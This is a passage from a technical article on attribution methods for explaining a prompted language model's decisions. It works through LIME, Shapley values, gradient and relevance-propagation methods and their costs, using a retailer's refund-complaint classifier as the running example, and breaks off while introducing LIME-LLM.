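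The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the second condition. The proof is for continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues note that it would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

Under these assumptions, a positive attribution does not establish that increasing a feature raises the score, nor does an attribution of zero establish that the model ignores the feature. The theorem concerns guarantees across a class of models, so a particular attribution may still be informative. To see whether the problem also arises in trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every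 case, both at finding the direction in which to change a feature and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. They did not test language models, so how often the problem arises with prompts remains unknown.

Several ways of answering such questions survive:

- The plain gradient reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature.
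- All the methods they tested work on linear models.
- A user can change the feature directly and run the model again.

Guaranteeing a result over a continuous range can take many runs. In one example with ten features and a limit on how fast the score can change, it took roughly 20,000 runs to detect sensitivity with over 90% reliability. The retailer's question is usually much narrower, such as whether the model would have accepted the complaint with a receipt. To find out, the retailer can change "I no longer have the receipt" to "I have the receipt" and screen the complaint again. The attribution is still useful for deciding which sentence to edit first.

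Nguyen points out that the theorem does not apply to integrated gradients on OLMoE because they are not complete there. This offers little reassurance, since failing one of the theorem's conditions does not provide the missing guarantee.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but it also proves a positive result for scores given to groups. This gives some support for scoring sentences instead of tokens, although the paper's method learns its groups during training, and they need not match sentence boundaries.

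### The time and memory of a backward pass

When a model only generates text, the software can discard most of a layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them. A backward pass uses those values again, because the derivative of each operation depends on its inputs, so the software must keep each layer's values until the backward pass reaches that layer.

Llama-3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers between layers. For a prompt of 2,048 tokens, keeping just one such list per token and layer, at two bytes per number, takes:

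80 × 2,048 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.7 GB

Each layer also produces several other lists, some of them longer, so the real total is several times higher. The weights take another 140 GB at two bytes each. If memory runs out, the software can store the values at only some layers and recompute the rest, which takes roughly one more forward pass.

Time is less of a concern, because a backward pass for an attribution takes about as much computation as a forward pass. It skips the gradients for the weights, which take up about half the computation of a backward pass during training. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports one example in which the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds on a workstation graphics card.

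### Newer gradient methods

Liu and colleagues' own method needs only one backward pass. They choose a quantity *L* that depends on the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the next-token probabilities. Each token's score is the length of the gradient of *L* with respect to that token's embedding:

influence of token *t* = ‖∂*L*/∂*x*ₜ‖

If *L* is the raw score of REJECT, this is a saliency map for text. Two other versions don't target a particular answer. Fisher Scope finds the tokens that most affect the whole probability distribution, by following the direction in which a small change to the hidden state alters that distribution most. Temperature Scope uses the length of the hidden state, which controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens, so it would show the retailer which sentences affected the model's confidence.

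Tests of Scope covered six models with up to about four billion parameters. Each test replaced the top-scored tokens with zeros and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best version of Scope did significantly better than the best older method. One of the other two comparisons was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better in the other, on German-to-English translation with Gemma-3 4B. Many of the margins were small. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the average score was −1.32 for the two Scope versions, −1.19 for integrated gradients and −0.26 for random deletion (more negative is better).

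The same results raise doubts about whether integrated gradients is worth the extra computation. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding takes a single backward pass, yet it clearly beat 20-point integrated gradients in six of the 12 combinations and clearly lost in only one.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use more of the model's internals. Their score for token *i* has three components:

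score of token *i* = *M*ᵢ × (β*S*ᵢ + γ*I*ᵢ)

*M*ᵢ measures how much information attention carries from the token to the answer's position. *S*ᵢ measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. *I*ᵢ measures how far the next-token probabilities shift when the software masks the token. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 by default. For a prompt of 500 tokens, each embedded as 4,096 numbers, a full table of second derivatives would have over four trillion entries, so Pramanik and colleagues estimate the curvature from random directions.

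The curvature term is meant to detect influence where the gradient is close to zero, but it helps only if the second derivative there is nonzero. In the earlier ReLU example, the second derivative at the input is also zero, so only the masking term would detect the contribution.

On GPT-J 6B and LongRA, a dataset with distracting sentences between related words, HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC, against 1.87 for integrated gradients. Soft-NC measures how the output distribution shifts when the tester perturbs the input according to the attribution scores. HETA's advantage was much smaller on a more traditional deletion measure with the same model and dataset, at 0.60 against 0.52. The Soft-NC scores are therefore not enough to conclude that HETA is five times as faithful as integrated gradients.

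HETA also needs more computing resources. On Llama-3.1 70B, with curvature computed only in the last six layers, 500 examples of 2,048 tokens took 1,180 seconds and used up to 74.5 GB of memory on one graphics card. The weights alone would need 140 GB at two bytes each, so they must have been compressed or partly stored elsewhere. HETA and Jacobian Scopes never give negative scores, so neither could show the retailer that the sentence about the fault counted against rejection.

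### Relevance propagation and attribution graphs

Relevance propagation does keep the sign. Like a gradient calculation, it works backwards through the network, but it passes down shares of the output score instead of derivatives. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the contributions in each layer must add up to the prediction's raw score. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 3 and a value of 6, with 4 coming from one input and 2 from another. A simple rule splits the relevance proportionally, giving the inputs 2 and 1. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) contrasts this fixed total with gradients, which can shrink or explode as they pass through many layers.

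Transformers need additional rules because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Early versions applied the rules only to attention and skipped the feedforward blocks. AttnLRP, a set of rules from 2024, covers the whole transformer and runs in a single backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies relevance rules to the record of operations that gradient software already keeps, so each model no longer needs its own code. These methods still lack implementation invariance.

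Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to investigate real mistakes by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, one with prompts averaging over 12,000 tokens. They attributed the difference in raw score between the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected the answer. They could find a suitable pair for only 17.0% to 40.7% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, and the attributions were informative in some but not all of those cases. The retailer would find a pair more easily, because ACCEPT is always the alternative to REJECT, and could attribute the difference between those two scores directly.

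Tan and colleagues also extend the method to attribution graphs, which record how relevance flows between the model's hidden states from one layer to the next. Other attribution graphs use transcoders, which are separately trained networks that translate a model's internal values into simpler features. According to Tan and colleagues, transcoder graphs can show fine detail but take a lot of computation and expertise, usually handle only short prompts, and require a new transcoder for each model. These limits would make them a poor fit for routine appeals.

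A third kind of graph traces influence through the text that the model generates. If a model writes "there is no proof of purchase" while reasoning and then answers REJECT, the sentence about the receipt may have affected the answer mainly through that step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents CAGE, which builds such a graph using an existing attribution method. With two eight-billion-parameter models and two datasets, adding CAGE to each of five attribution methods improved faithfulness in all 40 tests, by an average of 11%.

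## How LIME works and how many model calls it takes

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it treats the model as a black box and needs neither weights nor gradients, so the retailer could run it on a closed model through an API. "Local" means that the explanation only has to hold for inputs similar to the one in question.

### The algorithm

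The user first divides the input into *d* units. A mask is a list of *d* ones and zeros, with 1 for each unit to keep and 0 for each unit to remove. For the four sentences of the kettle complaint, the mask (1, 1, 0, 1) produces the complaint without the sentence about the receipt. An altered copy like this is called a perturbation. LIME then takes four steps:

1. Draw *N* masks at random. For each mask, the software picks how many units to remove, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones.
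2. Send the *N* perturbations to the model and record the output *f*(*z*) for each mask *z*.
3. Give each perturbation a weight π(*z*), which is larger the closer the perturbation is to the original input.
4. Fit a linear surrogate, *g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*_d*z*_d, by choosing the coefficients that minimise Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))².

The coefficients *w*₁ to *w*_d are the attributions. For long texts, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most *K* nonzero coefficients so that a person can read the result. They choose the *K* units with Lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of those units by ordinary least squares. With only four sentences, the retailer would not need this step.

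The published software treats each distinct word as a unit (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). Removing a word removes every occurrence of it, so removing "I" from the kettle complaint would change three sentences at once. The default number of perturbations is 5,000.

Ribeiro and colleagues give two reasons why a linear surrogate can imitate the model poorly. The model may be strongly nonlinear even close to the input, or the units may be unable to express what the model responds to. Their example of the second is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of image patches can explain. A user can detect a poor fit by comparing *g* with *f* on the perturbations, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting that comparison with the explanation.

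### A three-word example

Suppose the retailer also sorts product reviews, and one review of the kettle is "Not bad, cheap". The model returns the probability that a review is positive. Let *N*, *B* and *C* be 1 if "not", "bad" and "cheap" are present and 0 if they are absent, and suppose the model computes:

*f* = 0.5 + 0.2*C* − 0.4*B* − 0.1*N* + 0.7*NB*

The last term applies only when "not" and "bad" are both present, and it represents the fact that "not bad" is praise. Three units have eight possible masks:

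| Words present | Probability of a positive review |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| cheap | 0.7 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| bad, cheap | 0.3 |
| not | 0.4 |
| not, cheap | 0.6 |
| not, bad | 0.7 |
| not, bad, cheap | 0.9 |

If all eight masks have equal weight, the least-squares coefficient for a word is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "bad", the averages are 0.50 and 0.55, so its coefficient is −0.05. The same calculation gives 0.25 for "not" and 0.20 for "cheap".

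Leave-one-out uses only the full review and the three copies with one word missing. Removing only "not" lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, so "not" scores 0.6. Removing only "bad" lowers it to 0.6, so "bad" scores 0.3, and removing only "cheap" lowers it to 0.7, so "cheap" scores 0.2.

The two methods therefore give opposite answers about whether "bad" counted for or against a positive verdict, although neither is wrong. In this review, "bad" follows "not" and raises the score. Across all the altered reviews, half of which lack "not", it slightly lowers the score on average. A customer who asks why the model classified this review as it did probably wants the leave-one-out answer. The average better shows how the model treats the word in general.

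### The kernel width

LIME can give either answer, depending on how quickly the weights fall as units disappear. Mardaoui and Garreau show that in the text software the weight depends only on the number of units kept, *k*:

π = exp(−(1 − √(*k*/*d*))² / (2ν²))

The width ν is 0.25 by default (25 in the software). At this width, the full text of the review gets a weight of 1, and copies get 0.76 with one word missing, 0.24 with two missing and 0.0003 with all three missing. A copy missing only "not" gets the same weight as one missing only "cheap", even though removing "not" changes the meaning far more.

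Fitting the surrogate to the eight masks with different widths gives:

| Width setting | "not" | "bad" | "cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 25 (default) | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

As the width shrinks, only the full review and the copies with one word missing keep any appreciable weight, and LIME approaches leave-one-out. The coefficient of "bad" changes sign at a setting of about 70. (These fits include each mask once. The software's random sampling draws the empty review three times as often as any other altered copy, so a real run on so short a text would give different numbers.)

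The same thing happens with real classifiers. In one document that Mardaoui and Garreau examined, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied the version for records with numerical fields, where each unit is whether a field's value falls in a certain range. Its coefficients can also cancel out to zero at certain widths.

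Both papers also prove that LIME works as intended in some simple cases. If the model is linear, the tabular version gives coefficients proportional to the true ones, and fields that the model ignores get zero apart from sampling noise. For text, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that decide the output of a simple decision tree. A phrase like "not bad" is harder to explain because the effect of one word depends on the other. A retailer using LIME on such text should report the width and check whether the main scores keep their sign when it changes.

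### Shapley values

Shapley values, unlike LIME, do not need a kernel width. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. When they are used to explain a model, the units join the input one at a time, and a unit's Shapley value is the average change in output when it joins, taken over all possible orders.

In the review, "bad" contributes −0.4 if it joins before "not" and −0.4 + 0.7 = 0.3 if it joins after. Each case covers half of the six orders, so its Shapley value is −0.05. "Not" contributes −0.1 before "bad" and 0.6 after it, an average of 0.25, and "cheap" always contributes 0.2. The general formula groups together the orders in which the same set *S* of units comes first:

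φᵢ = Σ over sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of units and |*S*| is the number in the set. Shapley values satisfy completeness, so the three values add up to 0.4, the difference between 0.9 for the full review and 0.5 for the empty one. The leave-one-out scores add up to 1.1, because the joint effect of "not" and "bad" is counted in full for each word.

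The Shapley values match the equal-weight fit here because both methods split the effect of a pair of words equally. They differ when an effect depends on three words together. If the model added another 0.3 only when all three were present, Shapley values would give each word an extra 0.1, while the equal-weight fit would give each 0.075 and leave part of the change unexplained.

Lundberg and Lee connected Shapley values with LIME in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP. They showed that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if it uses the right weights, and that LIME's own weights are a heuristic choice that does not. Their regression method is Kernel SHAP. As Sarpong and Commey set out, its weight for a mask that keeps *k* of *d* units is:

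π = (*d* − 1) / (C(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*))

C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* units from *d*. With 20 units, a mask that keeps one or 19 has a weight of 0.05, and a mask that keeps ten has a weight of about one in a million. Kernel SHAP thus gives nearly empty inputs as much weight as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives high weight only to nearly complete ones. The formula gives the empty and full inputs infinite weight, so the software requires the surrogate to match the model exactly on both.

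*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that the two sets of weights divide nonlinear effects among the features quite differently. It also found that regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over sampled feature orders, both for a dense decision tree with 10 features and for a sparse one that used three of 100 features.

The regression is exact only if it includes every mask, and *n* units have 2ⁿ masks. That is 16 for the four sentences of the kettle complaint, 1,024 for ten sentences and over a million for 20. For longer inputs, users have to sample masks, which gives only an estimate. All these methods also rely partly on the model's outputs for fragments such as "not, cheap", which may be unlike any text the model normally receives.

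### When the same input gives different outputs

The calculations so far assume that the model always returns the same number for the same text. A language model's answers can vary between calls, which affects both the accuracy of the scores and the properties that justify Shapley values.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) worked out in *llmSHAP* which properties of Shapley values still hold when identical model calls can return different outputs. The direct way to compute Shapley values makes a new model call each time a set of units appears in the formula. In the review, the output for "bad, cheap" appears once in the score for "not", with weight −1/3, and once in each of the scores for "bad" and "cheap", with weight +1/6. If all three calls return 0.30, these terms cancel when the scores are added. If the call for "not" returns 0.36 instead, the sum of the scores falls from 0.40 to 0.38,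 and completeness fails.

Storing the first output for each set and reusing it restores completeness, because the set then has the same value every time it appears. It also reduces the number of calls from *n* × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ. But Naudot and colleagues warn that stored outputs can make the model look less random than it is. A second run could store different outputs and produce different scores that also add up to the correct total, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual scores are stable.

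Their other variant is a sliding window, which calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring units at a time while keeping the rest of the prompt intact:

| Method | Calls for *n* units | Calls for *n* = 10 | Completeness | Equal scores for interchangeable units | Zero for units without effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh calls | *n* × 2ⁿ | 10,240 | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley, stored outputs | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | yes | yes | yes |
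| Sliding window of 3 | 2³ × (*n* − 2) | 64 | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | *n* + 1 | 11 | no | yes | yes |

The "yes" entries in the last two columns hold only for the outputs the user observes. A unit scores zero if adding it never changes any observed output. When outputs vary at random, even an irrelevant unit will usually appear to change an output, so this guarantee rarely applies.

Naudot and colleagues tested the variants on GPT-4.1 mini at a temperature of 0.2. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms, with each symptom treated as a unit, and asked for the likely disease. The version with stored outputs stayed closest to the version with fresh calls, leave-one-out fluctuated the most, and the sliding window was in between. The test used one model and small inputs (four to ten symptoms in the timing runs), and the fresh-call scores used as the standard were themselves random, so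 the results are more useful for illustrating the theory than for ranking the methods.

To reduce the noise, the retailer can send each altered complaint several times and store the average answer. With text-only access, each answer counts as 1 for REJECT and 0 for ACCEPT, so a single answer has a standard deviation of up to 0.5. For four sentences and one answer per mask, the standard error of a Shapley value could be as high as 0.29, which is too high to compare a score of 0.60 with one of 0.03. With 50 answers per mask, or 800 calls, the error is at most 0.04. If the API returned reliable log-probabilities, 16 calls would be enough.

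### How many calls are enough

LIME averages out some of this noise without repeating any perturbation, because its regression pools the answers from all the masks. Ribeiro and colleagues allow *f* to be a plain 1 or 0, so the retailer can fit the surrogate to REJECT and ACCEPT answers. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post on applying such methods to language models, notes that without log-probabilities a user sees only changes in the most likely token, which makes explanations rougher. That is true when the model always gives its most likely answer, but when answers are sampled at random, the proportion of REJECTs still carries information about the underlying probability.

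If each unit has an even chance of staying in and all perturbations have equal weight, the standard error of a LIME coefficient is roughly:

standard error ≈ 2σ/√*N*

Here σ is the typical gap between the model's output and the surrogate's. In the review example the gap is 0.175 for every mask, so 200 random perturbations would give an error of about 0.025, just small enough to distinguish −0.05 from zero. If the model outputs only 0 or 1, σ is at most 0.5, and the error is at most about 0.03 with 1,000 calls and about 0.014 with 5,000.

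The number of units matters even though it does not appear in this formula, because more units usually means smaller scores. If a total effect of 0.4 is spread over 400 words, the average score is 0.001. Measuring a score that small with an error half its size could take four million 1-or-0 answers. Dividing the same text into ten sentences raises the average score to 0.04, and 2,500 answers would then give the same relative precision. This is a strong reason to use sentences as units when each call costs money.

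Some of the calls also contribute little to the explanation because the kernel gives their results a low weight. At the default width, a perturbation that keeps half of its units has a weight of 0.50, but one that keeps a tenth has a weight of only 0.02. The software draws both equally often, and each requires a model call.

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients converge as *N* grows, but their bound on the number of samples is far too loose for choosing *N*. The bound grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling that number multiplies the bound by 512. At the default width, it also contains the factor *e*¹⁶⁰, about 3 × 10⁶⁹. The theorem shows that this many samples would be enough, but LIME may need fewer. A practical alternative is to run LIME twice with different random masks and compare the scores.

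Published applications to language models have used far fewer than 5,000 calls. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP to four open-weight models with three to nine billion parameters. The models predicted company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. Each prompt listed the fields of one record and asked for a probability, and SHAP was used to explain the probability the model wrote in its response.

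To "remove" a field, AlMarri and colleagues replaced its value with values from five typical records and averaged the results. They used a version of SHAP that adds the fields in random orders, and they give the number of calls for a loan application with 21 fields as:

4 orders × (21 + 1) steps × 5 typical records = 440 calls

They estimated that Kernel SHAP would have taken 5 × 21² = 2,205 calls. Both this figure and the 440 calls come from formulas. The 440 assumes 22 steps per order, but the rule they used to set the number of orders assumes about 42, which would put the true figure nearer 840. Either way, they could explain 250 records from each dataset on two graphics cards. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) used the same set-up and reports the same 440 calls.

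The results gave reason not to trust the models. On average, the language models' SHAP values matched those of LightGBM, a conventional classifier trained on the data, on the direction of a field's effect only 55% to 60% of the time, depending on the dataset. AlMarri and colleagues also asked each model whether a field would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. Its answers matched its SHAP values for between 25% and 57% of the fields, where guessing would give 33%. But the models were weak predictors, averaging between 0.53 and 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, so their SHAP values may partly describe noise.

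### The price of an explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues could run 5,000 perturbations through a random forest in seconds. If each call to a language model takes four seconds, 5,000 calls made one after another would take more than five and a half hours.

The calls don't depend on one another, so the retailer can send many at once. With 50 running at a time, 1,000 four-second calls would take about 80 seconds instead of 67 minutes, if the provider's rate limits allow it. The price stays the same because the provider charges by the token.

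Take a prompt of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 perturbations, a common choice for sentence-level LIME. Suppose each perturbation keeps half of the text on average and each answer is 200 tokens long:

- Input: 1,000 calls × 1,000 tokens = 1 million tokens
- Output: 1,000 calls × 200 tokens = 200,000 tokens

In December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its most expensive current model for general use. The input costs $8 and the output costs another $8, so the explanation costs $16. OpenAI charges the same rates for GPT-6.2 Astra. The same calculation for other Claude models gives:

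| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost for *N* = 1,000 | Cost for *N* = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $16 | $80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $1 |

Anthropic halves all of these prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer, so the retailer can save money on an appeal that staff will review the next day. Switching to a cheaper model for the explanation wouldn't work, because it would explain a different model's decision.

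Output length affects the cost as much as *N* does. Asking for a one-word verdict would lower the price on Fable 5.2 to about $8 by removing nearly all of the output cost. Reasoning raises the cost because providers bill reasoning tokens as output. If the model generated 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each 200-token answer, the same 1,000 calls would cost $96.

### Why caching helps little

Providers also offer a discount called prompt caching, but it is not ideal for 1,000 versions of the same text. The provider saves the model's internal values for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins the same way. OpenAI charges 5% of the normal input price for reused tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra and 10% on most of its other recent models.

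The match has to be exact from the first token onwards. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code, a change anywhere in the saved beginning forces the model to recompute everything after it. This is because a token's internal values depend on all the tokens before it. LIME removes units at random throughout the text, so two perturbations usually diverge within the first few units. OpenAI also requires the reusable beginning to have at least 1,024 tokens, which is more than the average perturbation in the example contains. Saving text costs 25% more than processing it normally, so caching text that is never reused would increase the total cost.

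Caching does help if the prompt starts with a long text that the user leaves unchanged. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses this by keeping the question at the start and varying only the clarifications after it. The retailer could likewise put its policy first and alter only the complaint. Suppose the policy has 3,000 tokens and the complaint has 100, half of which remain on average. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the input for 1,000 calls would cost $24.40 without caching and about $1.63 with it. The kettle prompt, at 1,000 tokens, is slightly too short to be cached. Sending many calls at once can also reduce the benefit, because OpenAI may spread heavy traffic over machines that don't hold the saved values.

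### Budgeting for explanations

For the kettle complaint, 800 calls of 1,000 tokens would cost about $6.40 in input at Fable 5.2's price, or $3.20 as a batch. One word of output per call adds little if the model doesn't reason first. If reliable log-probabilities were available at the same price, 16 calls would be enough and would cost about 13 cents. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* puts the minimum for Shapley values at a couple of hundred calls. That is sensible for scoring tokens, but fewer calls are enough for scoring a few sentences when the outputs are stable.

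Whether the retailer can afford LIME depends mostly on how many decisions it wants to explain. With the 2,000-token prompt and 200-token answer, one decision on Fable 5.2 costs 2.4 cents, and explaining it with 1,000 perturbations costs about 670 times as much. Screening 100,000 complaints a month would cost $2,400. Explaining all of those decisions would be too expensive, at $1.6 million a month, but explaining 100 appeals would cost $1,600, or $800 if the calls are sent in batches.

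LIME therefore needs too many calls to routinely explain every decision a prompted model makes, but it is practical for occasional explanations. The method doesn't require 5,000 calls. The retailer can choose *N* based on how small a difference between sentences it needs to detect, and halving the error takes four times as many calls.

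## What happens when words are removed from a prompt

LIME, Shapley values and leave-one-out all score a unit of text by how the output changes when that unit is removed. But the model responds both to the missing information and to the remaining text, which may be ungrammatical or mean something different.

### Deleting part of an instruction

Suppose the retailer's prompt includes the rule "Do not refund customers who have no receipt" and ends with "Answer only ACCEPT or REJECT." The retailer decides to score the whole prompt and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

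| Deleted text | What the model returns | Probability that the answer starts with REJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | REJECT | 0.92 |
| "not" | ACCEPT | 0.05 |
| The final instruction | A letter refusing the refund | 0.01 |

Deleting "not" leaves a fluent rule with the opposite meaning, which the model correctly follows. The word's score of 0.87 therefore measures the effect of reversing the rule rather than removing it. The format instruction scores 0.91, although the model refuses the refund with or without it. The high score reflects only whether the letter begins with "Dear" or "REJECT".

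The retailer can avoid both problems by altering only the complaint. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, took the same precaution with datasets that pair a question with a document by never removing words from the question. But the scores then don't measure the policy's contribution.

Some prompts still set the same task after a word is removed. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2, and the stories were mostly negative in tone. Without "horrible", the average tone became positive, though many stories were still negative. The difference in tone is easy to interpret because both prompts ask for a short story about a dog.

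### Text unlike the training data

LIME often removes many words at once. With half its words gone, the kettle complaint might read "I kettle 3 March. stopped after weeks. I longer the. would money back." Researchers call such an input out of distribution because it is unlike the data the model learned from. Kim, Yi and colleagues warned in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) that explanations based on such inputs can mislead.

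Hase and colleagues explain that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output depends partly on accidents such as the random weights with which training began. The measurement itself isn't wrong, because for a given trained model, removing the words did cause the change in output. In their example, a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and the user then replaces a word with a mask token that the classifier never saw during training. Every explanation therefore compares the classifier's output for the word with its output for an unfamiliar token.

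They also removed the same words in five ways to measure how much the choice of replacement matters. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, setting the embeddings to zero lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token did. Since the same words were missing in both cases, the replacement must have caused the difference. Training the classifier on damaged texts as well as intact ones almost eliminated such differences, but the retailer can't retrain a closed model.

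A prompted model may be more sensitive to damaged text than a model trained for one task. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared two versions of Gemma-2b on SST-2, one fine-tuned for the task and one that only followed instructions. They replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens and counted a sentence as out of distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. When Kernel SHAP chose the tokens, the shares were:

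| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.6% | 81.4% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Token for unknown words | 1.3% | 99.8% |
| Fluent rewrite by a small language model | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The sentences the fine-tuned model received were no more natural, but fine-tuning had made it less sensitive to odd wording. For the prompted model, the share after deletion also depended on which tokens were deleted, and it was only 19.9% when a gradient method chose them.

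A model can still give a good answer when the text is unlikely. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all the nouns from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Large language models and smaller fine-tuned models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance. On ANLI, a harder test of the same skill, they kept only 14% to 29%.

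The damage also depends on how much the method removes. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that deleting one word, as leave-one-out does, lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers by only 1 to 5 points, whereas LIME's deletions lowered it by 16 to 26. Some of the larger drop comes from lost information, but leave-one-out clearly has less of a problem than LIME. Removing whole sentences instead of words also helps, because the remaining sentences are still grammatical.

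### Choosing what to put in the gap

Each way of removing "I no longer have the receipt." answers a different question:

| Method | Text in its place | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | None | What if the customer had not mentioned the receipt? |
| Mask | "_____" | What if the sentence were hidden but the gap visible? |
| Neutral filler | "I am writing about my order." | What if the customer had written something irrelevant? |
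| Fluent rewrite | "I still have the receipt." | What if the customer had written this instead? |

Deletion and the rewrite can give different results, because the model could treat a complaint that doesn't mention a receipt as incomplete.

Goethals and colleagues mostly replaced the removed words with underscores, which show the model that something was there, because models can overlook a gap. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), a test of whether models can spot omitted text, placeholders made the omissions easier to detect. Placeholders also keep the remaining words in their original positions. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) found that deleting words such as "the" and "of" hurt language models more than masking them did.

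Most generative models have not learned to treat a mask as missing information. An exception is the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which learned to predict masked tokens at every position. Removing small words can also affect a model's answers. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing "a" from prompts made question answering worse, while removing "the" had almost no effect.

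### Averaging over plausible words

Kim and colleagues proposed replacing a word with every plausible alternative and averaging the results, a method called input marginalization. BERT supplies the probability of each alternative *v* given the rest of the text:

average output = Σ over *v* of P(*v* | rest of the text) × *f*(text with *v*)

The word's score is the difference between the original output and this average, which Kim and colleagues calculate in log-odds. Every altered text is fluent, but the method has a serious flaw. Suppose that BERT fills the gap in "I no longer have the ___" with "receipt" 90% of the time and "box" 10% of the time, and that the probability of REJECT is 0.92 with "receipt" and 0.40 with "box":

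- Average output: 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.868
- Score for "receipt": 0.92 − 0.868 = 0.052

"Receipt" scores close to zero because it is easy to guess, even though changing it to "box" lowers the probability by 0.52. Pham and colleagues found the same pattern in real explanations. In a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, and the word's score stayed near zero even after they randomised the classifier's final layer. On four tests whose design favoured neither method, they found no evidence that input marginalization was better than deleting the word.

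*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to generative models, using each model's own probabilities instead of BERT's. Easily guessed tokens again tended to score near zero. The method needs the model's probabilities for the tokens in the prompt as well as those in the answer, so Shilpika and colleagues ran it on small open models.

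Pham and colleagues also found that deletion tests favour explanation methods that remove words the same way the test does. On SST-2, leave-one-out scored better than input marginalization when the test deleted words (0.424 against 0.473, where lower is better). Input marginalization scored better when the test replaced words using BERT (0.492 against 0.507). A deletion test therefore can't show which kind of removal is best.

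### LIME-LLM

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, keep LIME's masks and surrogate but have a second language model fill the gaps. For each mask, the second model writes exactly one text. It must copy the kept words exactly and replace the others, following one of two instructions:

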